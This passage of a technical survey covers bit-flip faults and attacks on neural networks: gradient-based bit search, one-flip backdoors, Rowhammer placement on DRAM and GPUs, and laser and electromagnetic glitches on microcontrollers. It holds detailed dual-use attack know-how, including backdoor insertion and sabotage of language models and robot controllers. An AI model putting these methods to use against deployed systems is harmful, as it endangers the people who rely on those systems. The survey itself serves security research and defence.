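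For 8 bits, (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845, and the top bit contributes 128², or 16,384, three quarters of the total. In floating point, flipping exponent bit j (counted from 0) multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j), or by 2¹²⁸ for the top exponent bit. The floating-point formulas leave out NaN and infinity, which did so much damage in the U-Net, so they understate how fragile the format is.

The same analysis covers the scales and zero points that quantized weights share. In a layer of 9,216 8-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, about one random flip in 1,800 would hit the scale or zero point and distort every weight in the layer. Bacellar and colleagues call this failure rare but potentially catastrophic. They also warn that their numbers do not apply to faults that strike several related bits together.

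### Language models

Language models usually store their weights in 16-bit floating point, where flips in exponent bits also do the most damage. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the weights and intermediate values of three openly available language models on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so one wrong token can alter everything that follows. In the study, faults did more harm while the model was processing the prompt or producing the first token than later on. The timing matters most for brief faults in computation, because a flipped weight in memory is wrong at every stage.

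Huang and colleagues also found that early blocks of the models partly corrected errors. In the U-Net, however, early layers were among the most sensitive, so a layer ranking from one type of network may not apply to another.

Other recent campaigns concentrate on errors in computation. *ReaLM* does so for the 32-bit results of 8-bit matrix multiplications: *ReaLM* (2025) describes flips in these results in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports 4,000 runs per model with faults in randomly selected instructions on a graphics processor. One fault led to abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault acted independently, eight would be expected to disturb

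1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

of runs, almost exactly the measured share. Faults in instructions can also crash the program, so these percentages do not carry over to flips in stored weights.

Bacellar and colleagues point to the Parameter Vulnerability Factor, a measure that Jiao and colleagues proposed in 2024 to assess how silent data corruption affects models in production.

### Rare failures in a random sample

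An average error rate can be low even if some flips cause severe errors. In the float32 U-Net with ReLU, the standard deviation of the error rate was 16.91%, four times the mean, because a few locations had severe errors and most had almost none. For the pruned and quantized version, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues give a mean of 0.76%, but the mean of the nonzero error rates alone is 28.23%. Most flips do nothing, and a few spoil a large part of the image.

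A test with no failures can still miss rare ones. If a random flip has probability q of causing a failure, the probability that 150 flips are all harmless is (1 − q)¹⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.02. So after 150 harmless flips, we can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 2% of flips cause a failure. After 1,550 harmless flips, the limit falls to about 0.2%. These limits apply only to the inputs tested, because a flip that is harmless on those inputs may cause a failure on others.

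A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average but almost no information about the worst case. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, 1,550 flips cover about one bit in 5,000, so the test would almost certainly miss a single exceptionally damaging bit. Combinations of flips are even harder to cover. The unpruned quantized U-Net has about 249 million bits, which gives about 31 quadrillion possible pairs of flips, and a campaign that flips one bit at a time tests none of them.

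## How an attacker finds the most damaging bits

An attacker who knows a network's weights can find highly damaging bits without testing every bit or combination of bits. Training software already computes the gradient, which measures how strongly each weight affects the network's errors. In 2019, a gradient-based search found the 13 flips cited by Wang and colleagues, which ruined an image classifier. Some later attacks need only one or two flips, and others work without knowing the weights.

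### Progressive bit search

Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when a parameter changes. Training uses it to adjust every parameter so that the loss falls. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, used the same calculation to make the loss rise. Their attacker tries to solve this problem:

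maximize L(f(x; B′), t), subject to D(B′, B) ≤ N.

B is the stored bits of the weights, and B′ is those bits after the attack. D is the number of bits that differ between them, and N is the number of flips allowed. The network f processes a small batch of inputs x, and the loss L compares its outputs with t, the outputs of the intact network. Since t comes from the network itself, the attacker needs sample inputs but not the correct answers.

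An exact solution would require trying every combination of flips. Progressive bit search instead adds one flip per round:

1. Run the batch through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient among those whose flip should raise the loss.
3. Flip each layer's candidate in turn, measure the loss and restore the bit.
4. Keep the flip that raised the loss most, then start again with the damaged network.

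A network with 20 layers needs only 20 trial flips per round, even if it has a hundred million weights.

A single neuron with two int8 weights shows how the ranking works. Suppose it computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "road" if y is positive. The stored weights are 60 and 20 with a scale of 0.01, so w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.2. For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, y is 1 and the answer is "road". A common loss for this answer is ln(1 + e^(−y)), which is 0.31 here. The gradient for one bit of a weight is

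−1/(1 + e^y) × x × S × v,

where x is the weight's input, S is the scale and v is what the bit is worth in two's complement. For the top bit of w₂, this gives −0.269 × 2 × 0.01 × (−128) = 0.69. The table lists this bit and four others.

| Bit | Value now | Gradient | Loss after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, bit 7 (top) | 0 | +0.34 | 0.84 |
| w₁, bit 6 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| w₂, bit 7 (top) | 0 | +0.69 | 1.75 |
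| w₂, bit 6 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| w₂, bit 4 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

A positive gradient means the loss rises if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and a negative gradient means it rises if the bit goes from 1 to 0. Bit 6 of w₂ has a large negative gradient, but it is already 0, and setting it to 1 would only strengthen the "road" output. The search therefore flips the top bit of w₂. This changes the stored number from 20 to −108, y falls to −1.56, and the neuron no longer outputs "road". Although w₂ is the smaller weight, changing it by one step moves y more because its input is larger.

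The gradient predicted that the loss would rise by 0.69, but it rose by 1.44. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas flipping the top bit changes an int8 weight more than flipping any other bit. The trial flips in step 3 correct for this error when the search compares layers.

### Thirteen flips among 93 million bits

Rakin, He and Fan tested the search on ResNet-18, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With 8-bit weights, its accuracy was 69.5%. The search used a batch of 256 images and needed a median of 13 flips over five trials to push accuracy below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The weights occupy 93,516,096 bits, so the attack changed about one bit in seven million. ResNet-50, with more than twice as many bits, needed 11 flips.

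When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits of the 8-bit ResNet-18, accuracy dropped by only about 0.6%. The chance that 100 random flips include even one of a given set of 13 bits is about 1 in 72,000, but other sets of bits would also ruin the network. The researchers also trained a network with a flipped bit in every batch, but this did not make it more robust. They attribute this to the size of the search space, which always leaves other vulnerable bits.

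The attack research concentrated on quantized networks because an attacker hardly needs to search for damaging bits in a float32 network. Flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to make the float32 ResNet-18 malfunction. Among quantized networks, storing weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 did not clearly change the number of flips needed.

The position of the layer mattered more in some networks. In VGG16, trained to sort small images into ten classes, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, whereas 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. An error in the first layer passes through every later layer and can grow as it does.

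### How far the number of flips varies

The figure of 13 comes from one trained network. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers five times each, from different random starting weights, and attacked each trained copy five times. Both classifiers have 8-bit weights and ten classes, so random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The table shows how the average number of flips varied among the five copies of each classifier.

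| Accuracy the attack must reach | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

At the usual goal of 11%, one copy of ResNet-20 needed about four times as many flips as another. A researcher who tests a defence on a single copy could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the defence.

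Most of the flips add little to the attack. After bringing VGG-11's accuracy down to 25%, the search needed another 29 to 94 flips to reach 11%, although the network was already useless. Hector and colleagues criticize the standard threat model for setting no limit on the number of flips, known as the attacker's budget. In practice, an attacker can usually make only a limited number because fault injection is difficult and the device may detect it. The researchers recommend that studies either fix a budget or report results for several accuracy goals.

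The accuracy of a publicly available VGG-11 collapsed after only 10 flips, but this result is misleading. Each layer of the network had one weight with a magnitude near 3, while the rest were close to zero. The largest weight sets the scale for the whole layer, so flipping a bit of any small weight caused an unusually large error.

Progressive bit search can also overestimate the number of flips an attacker needs. Hector and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the front of a fully connected network. The search put almost all its flips in the last layer, where the gradients were largest. When they restricted it to the first layer, it lowered accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. The standard search evaluates one flip at a time, so it can miss flips that do most of their damage in combination. The flips it finds are enough for an attack, but a better search might need fewer.

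### Output-specific attacks and backdoors

The same search can serve an output-specific attack if the attacker changes the loss. Rakin, He and colleagues (2021), in *T-BFA*, minimized the sum of two terms:

loss(images of the chosen class, false label) + loss(all other images, correct labels).

The first term rewards the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the second penalizes any other change. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, 27 flips among 88 million bits made the network label every image of a hen as a goose. Accuracy on other images was 59.35%, roughly ten points below the intact network in the 2019 experiments, a drop that an owner monitoring overall accuracy might notice.

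A backdoor is harder to notice because the wrong answer appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern that the attacker adds to a road sign. According to Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, earlier attacks that installed backdoors by flipping bits needed tens or even hundreds of flips. Their own attack, OneFlip, finds a suitable weight in a full-precision network and flips just one of its bits. Across four image datasets, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on normal images fell by an average of only 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip backdoor for quantized networks, so the smaller range of int8 weights does not rule out such attacks.

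A fault injection campaign that measures only average accuracy would probably miss a OneFlip backdoor even if it happened to flip the right bit, because its test images would not contain the trigger. The same flip would be almost harmless unless someone supplied the trigger.

### Flips in the program code

Some attacks leave the weights alone and change the code that runs the network. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that flipping one bit in running code can be enough for such an attack. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied networks compiled into machine code for a particular processor. Networks with the same structure have the same code even if their weights differ, so an attacker can look for vulnerable bits in copies with other weights.

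The researchers trained ten such copies on random noise with made-up labels, compiled them, and looked for code bits whose flip reduced every copy to chance accuracy, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, without crashing it. About 70% of these bits also worked on the victim, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen code bits. On a desktop computer with ordinary DDR4 memory, the attack needed an average of 1.4 flips, and 71% of attempts succeeded with the first flip. Preparation took about 41 hours per program, but an attacker can reuse the result on any network with the same structure and compiler.

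A code error can do so much damage because it affects every input. One program compares two numbers to decide whether a thread, one of several parallel strands of computation, has work to do. One flip made the comparison instruction read the wrong register, and all the threads skipped their work. Quantization offered little protection, since attacks on programs for quantized networks needed only 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average.

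These results also matter for random errors. In the quantized ResNet50 program, Chen and colleagues found 15,846 vulnerable bits among the 728,712 bits of code, or about one in 46. The network's 23.5 million weights occupy about 188 million bits, so a random flip somewhere in the weights or code has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of hitting a vulnerable code bit. Code errors cause more failures than this suggests, because the researchers did not count flips that crash the program. A fault-injection campaign that flips only parameters misses both these crashes and the failures caused by vulnerable code bits.

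### Robots

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied gradient search to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They scored each bit by multiplying the gradient for its weight by the exact change the flip would cause in that weight. Unlike progressive bit search, their method computes the gradient once and chooses all the flips together.

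To choose which bits to flip, the attack maximizes the robot's movement in one fixed direction. Maximizing the squared distance from the robot's normal movement fails at the start because that distance is zero before the first flip. Zero is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and doesn't show which bits to flip. For one model, π0, using a fixed direction reduced the number of flips needed to about 100, from about 1,000 with a goal that rewarded large movements in any direction.

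OpenVLA, which chooses movements from a fixed set of values, failed after very few targeted flips. On one set of simulated tasks, three flips cut its success rate from 88% to zero in 50 attempts. On three other sets, one to five flips were enough. With 300 random flips, the success rate on the first set was 80%. The paper calls random flips harmless, and the drop from 88% to 80% could well be due to chance in a test this small.

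Models that build each movement in a series of small steps needed about 100 to 300 chosen flips. On a real robot arm, the intact model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, the model with random flips in 16, and the model with 100 chosen flips in none. Gao and colleagues made all the flips by changing stored values in software, so they did not test whether an attacker could flip these bits in real memory.

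### CoarseHammer: choosing arrays instead of bits

Progressive bit search requires knowing the weights' values and finding particular bits. CoarseHammer, the attack that Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) present in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, requires neither. It targets the small arrays of numbers that remain in high precision after quantization, and it can use any bit in them. In vision and speech networks, these arrays are the int32 biases, the same parameters that caused most of the errors in the quantized U-Net. In language models, they are normalization values and some biases.

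The attacker can pick these arrays by size and number format alone. Flipping bit k of an int32 bias changes it by 2^k steps, whatever its value. The network adds the bias to every output of one filter, so flipping a high bit pushes all those outputs to the top or bottom of the int8 range for every input.

Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in each array of six vision and speech networks. The expected squared change in the networks' final scores was between 65 and 12,000 times as large for a typical bias array as for a typical int8 array. In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision array lowered accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in an int8 array did not lower it.

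The main test assumed ideal placement, where every bit the attacker selects flips. In each run, the researchers flipped random bits in the high-precision arrays one at a time until accuracy fell to chance or they reached a limit. The limit was 32 flips for the vision and speech networks and 64 for four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The vision and speech networks fell to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs, and the language models in at least 81.5%. Successful runs took a median of 14 flips for ResNet50, the most resistant of the vision and speech networks, and 24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most resistant language model.

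On four of the smaller networks, CoarseHammer typically needed 2 to 4 flips, while progressive bit search needed 6 to 19. Random bits did better than carefully chosen ones because the original search considers only weights, where the int8 format limits the damage from even the most harmful flip.

The random baseline used the same networks but spread the flips over all parameter bits. After up to 64 flips, median accuracy was virtually unchanged on five of the six smaller networks. The exception was DS-CNN, a speech network with only 22,600 parameters, which fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. The main reason is the share of bits in int32 arrays, which ranges from 0.2% to 9.7% across the six networks and is highest in DS-CNN. If this share is s, the probability that at least one of n random flips hits such an array is

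1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With 64 random flips, the chance that at least one lands in the int32 arrays is about 12% if they hold 0.2% of the bits and over 99% if they hold 9.7%. A hit is not always enough, because flipping a low bit of a bias changes little. Still, 33.4% seems low for DS-CNN, since about six of the 64 flips should land in its int32 arrays and CoarseHammer typically needs only two to four there. The figure may instead refer to 32 flips, the limit in the main test for this type of network. About three would then land in those arrays, which fits the figure better.

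Biases tend to make up a larger share of the parameters in small networks, because doubling the number of filters in every layer doubles the biases but roughly quadruples the weights. As with the pruned U-Net, each random flip is therefore more dangerous, but flips are also rarer. DS-CNN has about 19,000 bits in int32 arrays, and at 20 FIT per megabit, radiation would flip one of these bits about once in 300,000 years.

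In the language models, 64 random flips reduced accuracy to chance in up to 12.5% of runs. High-precision arrays hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 flips would hit them in fewer than 3% of runs, which is too few to explain most of these failures. The other failures must come from the quantized weights or data stored with them. The scales are a possible cause, since formats for language models typically store one for each small block of weights.

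CoarseHammer also works when the weights change after the attacker has chosen the targets. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six smaller networks for 50 passes through the data and flipped up to four bits before each pass. More training can make a list of chosen weight bits obsolete, but it does not change which arrays are small and stored in high precision. Four of the networks reached chance accuracy in every run. The other two recovered somewhat between flips, but mean accuracy fell from about 95% to 16% for ResNet18 and from about 96% to 25% for ResNet50.

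## How a chosen bit is made to flip in real memory

An attacker who knows which bit flips do the most damage still needs a way to cause them on the device. The method depends mainly on where the device stores its weights. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists Rowhammer for weights in DRAM and laser pulses for weights in SRAM. The table adds flash and the other main methods.

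| Method | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Stored bits in DRAM | Until something rewrites the data |
| Laser pulse on SRAM | Stored bits | Until something rewrites the data |
| Laser pulse on flash | A value on its way to the processor | One read |
| Voltage or clock glitch | An instruction, read or calculation in progress | One operation, unless the program stores the result |
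| Electromagnetic pulse | The same, and in some tests stored bits | One operation, or until something rewrites the data |
| Interference on a shared FPGA | A neighbouring circuit's calculations or on-chip data | One operation, or until something rewrites the data |

Rowhammer might therefore reach the model on a board that runs Linux from DRAM, but it cannot touch a microcontroller's flash.

### Rowhammer and weak cells

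DRAM arranges its cells in rows. The chip activates a whole row to read any bit in it, and each activation makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge a little faster. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, which are typically 32 to 64 milliseconds apart, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its value. The program only has to read its own data, which the operating system allows.

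Newer memory generally needs fewer activations to flip a bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measured minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power DRAM common in phones and small boards. Activations in the same part of the chip must be about 45 nanoseconds apart, so about 1.4 million fit in a 64-millisecond refresh interval. Manufacturers responded with circuits that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. But these circuits can track only a few rows, and attackers get past them by also activating decoy rows.

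Even so, most cells never flip, and the locations of the few weak cells that do are fixed for each chip. Abumandour and colleagues cite tests of 40 DDR4 modules in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that weak cells stay in the same places after a restart, although they may flip in a different direction.

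The chosen bit has to be stored in a cell that is already weak, because an attacker cannot make a cell weak. To find weak cells, the attacker first hammers their own program's memory and records where bits flip. The attacker then has to get the victim's data into those places. The operating system hands out memory in blocks of 4 kibibytes, called frames, and Linux tends to reuse the most recently freed frame first. If the attacker frees a suitable frame just before the victim needs one, the victim's data is likely to end up there.

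The frame must have a weak cell at the same position as the target bit. Data keeps its order within a 4-kibibyte page wherever the operating system puts the page, so the page's 5,000th bit can flip only if the frame's 5,000th cell is weak.

### The odds of finding a matching frame

Abumandour and colleagues calculated how likely an attacker is to find suitable frames after searching 1 GiB of memory, which contains m = 262,144 frames. Let p be the probability that a given cell is weak. If an attack needs r exact bits, each in a different page, their model gives each bit an equal share of the frames:

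P(exact) = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r, or about (mp/r)^r when mp/r is small.

With 0.01 weak cells per million, p is 10⁻⁸. For one exact bit, the probability is 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.0026. Progressive bit search needs an average of 28 flips to ruin ResNet-20, and for 28 exact bits the probability is

(0.00262/28)²⁸ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

CoarseHammer accepts a flip in any bit of the small high-precision arrays. If an average target page contains b such bits, and the attack again divides the frames equally among the pages, the probability that at least one flip lands is

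P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)^(mb).

For the six vision and speech networks, this is between 0.948 and 1.000, even with 0.01 weak cells per million. The lowest value corresponds to about 1,100 target bits per page, or 35 int32 biases in a page of 32,768 bits. One flip is often not enough to ruin a network, so Abumandour and colleagues simulated the whole attack at this density of weak cells. It reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs.

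At the DDR4 median of 33 weak cells per million, an attacker is almost certain to find a frame for one exact bit. A one-flip attack such as OneFlip would therefore have little trouble with placement on a typical module. For 28 exact bits, the formula still gives a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁶.

That last figure is misleading because it results mainly from dividing the frames among the 28 bits. The division gives each bit only about 9,400 frames, but an attacker could use any frame for any page. Across the whole gibibyte, each bit has an average of 8.7 matching frames, and two bits will rarely compete for the same one. Without the division, the probability of placing all 28 bits is above 99%. With 0.01 weak cells per million, removing the division makes no practical difference, because the probability is still only about 5 × 10⁻⁷³.

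A more serious obstacle on typical memory is that several chosen bits may lie in the same page. The attacker then needs one frame with weak cells in both places. At the DDR4 median, the expected number of such frames in 1 GiB is

262,144 × (33 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 0.0003.

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which fill only 66 memory pages in int8. If the 28 bits to be flipped are spread at random, at least two will almost certainly share a page. Small networks are therefore harder targets for an attack whose list of bits is fixed in advance.

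### DeepHammer: searching only among bits that can flip

DeepHammer avoids this problem by examining the memory before choosing the bits. Yao and colleagues first recorded the weak cells and the direction in which each one flips. They then ran a gradient-based search that considered only bits that had a suitable frame and preferred those with several. This restriction did little to weaken the attack because flipping any of many different sets of bits will ruin a network.

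The researchers attacked 12 quantized networks for image and speech recognition. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced each network's accuracy to roughly that of random guessing, and the attack took minutes after the preparation. Additional flips in the wrong places weakened the effect, so the researchers also had to keep other weak cells from flipping. *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) identifies the hardware as an Intel i7-3770 desktop processor.

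DeepHammer still needs enough weak cells. If 0.01 cells per million are weak, 1 GiB of memory contains about 86 of them. In simulations by Abumandour and colleagues, DeepHammer flipped more bits at this rate than CoarseHammer did, but it never reduced accuracy to chance because too few of the damaging int8 weights could be matched to a weak cell.

Placement matters much less for float32 networks. According to Abumandour and colleagues, a Rowhammer attacker in Hong and colleagues' 2019 study damaged a float32 VGG16 without knowing where the flips landed, because so many of the network's parameters are vulnerable.

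### Attacks on graphics cards

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, with ECC switched off. They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they hammered, but these were enough to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. One bit in every 16 is a top exponent bit, so in a network with millions of weights an attacker has many chances to place one on a weak cell.

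In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same card, again without ECC, but attacked the page table, which the card uses to locate each program's data. A flip there can give the attacker's program control over its own page table, and so access to all of the card's memory. The attacker can then write any value anywhere in that memory and no longer needs a weak cell under each chosen bit. The researchers changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, an Nvidia library that many networks use for matrix arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, although the weights were intact.

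Later attacks produced far more flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammered the rows next to the victim's data harder than the decoy rows. On four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. That is between 9 and 45 flips per million bits, up from about 0.002, and is comparable to ordinary DDR4. On the A6000, the attack also worked with ECC switched on, because some flips occurred in groups too large for ECC to correct.

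### CoarseHammer on a desktop PC

Abumandour and colleagues ran the full CoarseHammer attack on a PC with an Intel Coffee Lake processor, current software and memory with built-in Rowhammer protection. The victim program loaded its network with PyTorch, a widely used framework. The attacking program had no special privileges and did not read the model file, but it ran on the same processor core as the victim and knew the network's structure.

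Linux randomizes the addresses at which a program keeps its data, so the attacker could not know exactly where each array would go. But the order in which PyTorch requests memory depends on the arrays' sizes and types, not their values. The researchers loaded a dummy network of the same shape many times and noted which requests were likely to be for the target arrays. They then arranged for the victim to receive frames with weak cells for those requests, and hammered all of these frames without checking which array was in which frame.

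The table shows the median accuracy after the attack and the average number of flips per load, both with 16 such frames.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance accuracy | Flips in target arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
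| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Four language models | 56.5% to 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 64 to 67 |

The smallest networks were the hardest to hit. With four frames instead of 16, at least one flip landed in 98.9% or more of loads for ResNet18, ResNet50 and the language models, but in fewer than half for ResNet8 and DS-CNN. The target arrays in these two networks fill only a small part of each page, so a weak cell often holds other data. Stray flips sometimes crashed the program, though in fewer than 3% of loads for the vision and speech networks.

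DS-CNN and MobileNetV1 are small enough for embedded use, but here they ran on a PC. The Rowhammer attacks (DeepHammer, the three attacks on graphics cards and CoarseHammer) all ran on desktop or workstation hardware rather than embedded boards.

### Rowhammer in phones and small boards

However, the memory in embedded boards is also vulnerable. In 2016, van der Veen and colleagues presented Drammer, which used Rowhammer to give an ordinary Android app full control of a phone without exploiting a software bug. Lin and colleagues mention a later attack that hammered LPDDR memory through the graphics processor inside an ARM chip. GPUBreach's survey of earlier work lists LPDDR4 to LPDDR6 among the vulnerable memory types and includes ARM processors. Abumandour and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Kaur, Srivastav and Ghoshal on precise Rowhammer flips in embedded devices.

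Jetson boards combine ARM processors with LPDDR memory, so the physical effect probably also occurs on at least some of them. Whether an attacker could use it to ruin a network depends on how many weak cells the memory has, what protection it contains and how the software places the model in memory. Drammer suggests a simpler route, in which an attacker who gains full control of a device overwrites the model directly instead of flipping its bits one by one.

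Weak cells also differ from chip to chip, so an attacker who has mapped one board would have to map the next one too, even if both run the same network. This makes it harder to turn a successful test on one unit into an attack on a whole product line, although the attacking program could map each board itself.

### Laser pulses on a microcontroller

*Laser Fault Injection against Embedded Neural Network Model* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) explains why a laser aimed at a microcontroller's flash can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse.

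A flash cell stores a bit as charge on an isolated part of a transistor. To read the bit, the chip sends a current through the cell and compares that current with a reference. A charged cell lets little current through and reads as 0, while an uncharged cell lets more through and reads as 1. A laser pulse on the same line adds current, which can lift the total above the reference and make a 0 read as 1. If the cell already reads as 1, the added current makes no difference. The stored charge doesn't change, so the error lasts for only one read.

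The damage can still be large. Setting the top bit of an int8 weight turns 32 into −96, and setting one exponent bit of a float32 weight turns 2 into 512. But a negative int8 weight already has a 1 in its top bit, so the laser cannot flip the bit that would change the weight most.

In the 2023 study, Dumont and colleagues tested a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 with 128 kilobytes of flash. They milled away part of the package to expose the silicon and made the program signal the laser when the processor was loading a weight. The chip reads 32 bits at a time, which is four int8 weights. The position of the laser selects one of the 32 bits, and the timing of the pulse selects which group of four weights it affects. A single fixed laser spot can reach only one weight in each group, or a quarter of all the weights, during one run. The equipment had a second spot, which raised this to half.

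The researchers first fired at every weight rather than selecting particular ones. Changing five bits cut the accuracy of a tiny network that distinguishes three iris species from 96% to 30%, about the level of guessing. A digit recognizer with 620 parameters started at 92% accuracy and lost 65.5 percentage points when 25 bits changed.

They then chose the bits for the digit recognizer with a modified progressive bit search, limited to changes from 0 to 1 in bits that the laser could reach without moving. They aimed the laser at the top bit of every fourth weight and fired it only for the chosen bits. Accuracy fell to 39% after five changed bits and to 25% after ten, and another ten changes had no further effect. Ten chosen bits did about as much damage as 25 unchosen ones. The measurements closely matched a software simulation, so an engineer could find the dangerous bits in simulation before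 going to a laser laboratory.

Dumont and colleagues expect the method to work on larger networks and consider the layout of the chip's memory the main difficulty. The tested networks were fully connected, so the processor loaded each weight once per run. Larger networks may also be harder to attack if they have convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. If the program reads a weight from flash again for each position, the laser has to hit every read to have the same effect as a permanent flip.

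### Voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitches

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and signals must travel through its logic and settle before the next step begins. A clock glitch starts the next step too early, while a voltage glitch briefly changes the supply voltage so that signals arrive late. Either can make the processor store a wrong value or skip an instruction. An electromagnetic pulse causes similar errors by inducing voltage changes in part of the chip. According to *DeepLaser* (2018), electromagnetic pulses allow fairly precise targeting, but a laser is the most precise of the common methods and can flip single bits.

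Skipping one instruction can do as much harm as changing several weights. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) applied electromagnetic and laser pulses to an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller. It ran a network that sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes and scored 77% on the 100 test images.

In the first layer, a loop calculates the filters one at a time, and a branch instruction at the end of each pass sends the program back to the start of the loop. Skipping that instruction ends the loop early. Accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, when the skip happened at the first filter, but hardly changed when it happened after 16 of the 32 filters, which suggests that the network did not need most of the later ones.

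Ending the loop very early could also make the network repeat its previous answer, because the results from the previous image were still in RAM. Gaine and colleagues point out that a face recognition system might then accept an unauthorized person who comes right after an authorized one. The fault does not change the stored weights, and the next correct run overwrites the old results in RAM.

Biases were vulnerable here too, even though this software stores them in 8 bits. A fault during loading could replace a bias with an unrelated large number, such as a memory address. In tests on four individual biases, a single laser fault reduced accuracy from 77% to between 26% and 41%, and electromagnetic faults reduced it to between 35% and 56%. Faulting one of the biases made the network classify about half of the images as T-shirts. Faults in the ReLU function did less harm, reducing accuracy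 to 74% with the laser and 61% with electromagnetic pulses.

The electromagnetic equipment cost about 30,000 euros and the laser equipment about 100,000. The electromagnetic method did not require opening the package, but it was less repeatable and often froze or restarted the chip. Pulses worked only within an area of 200 by 100 micrometres on a chip 4 millimetres wide. As in the laser study on flash, the researchers had added a timing signal to the program. An attacker without one would have to recognize the right moment from outside, perhaps from the electromagnetic pattern of the program's loops.

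*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks of this kind on a range of embedded hardware. Early laser attacks made an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, skip instructions in activation functions, but they needed 5 to 15 faults and became less effective as the network grew. A clock glitch on another 8-bit chip ended the network's last calculation early, so the network gave the same answer for every input. In a test of Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small USB accelerator, 21% of electromagnetic pulses caused a wrong classification, although the researchers had no inside knowledge of the network.

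In one of the surveyed attacks, Ordonez and Yang (2024) used clock glitches to steer a network's answers towards several classes. They ran it on the KV260, the same FPGA board that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used for their U-Net. According to Hommes and colleagues, the clock attacks on FPGAs assume that the attacker has access to the hardware design and can alter the internal clock. The result therefore shows that the board's calculations can be disturbed, but it is weak evidence that an outsider could disturb them.

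Electromagnetic pulses can also alter stored data. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which Goswami and colleagues used such pulses to corrupt weights in non-volatile memory on the Zedboard, another FPGA board, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. The corruption lasts, unlike the effect of a laser pulse during a read.

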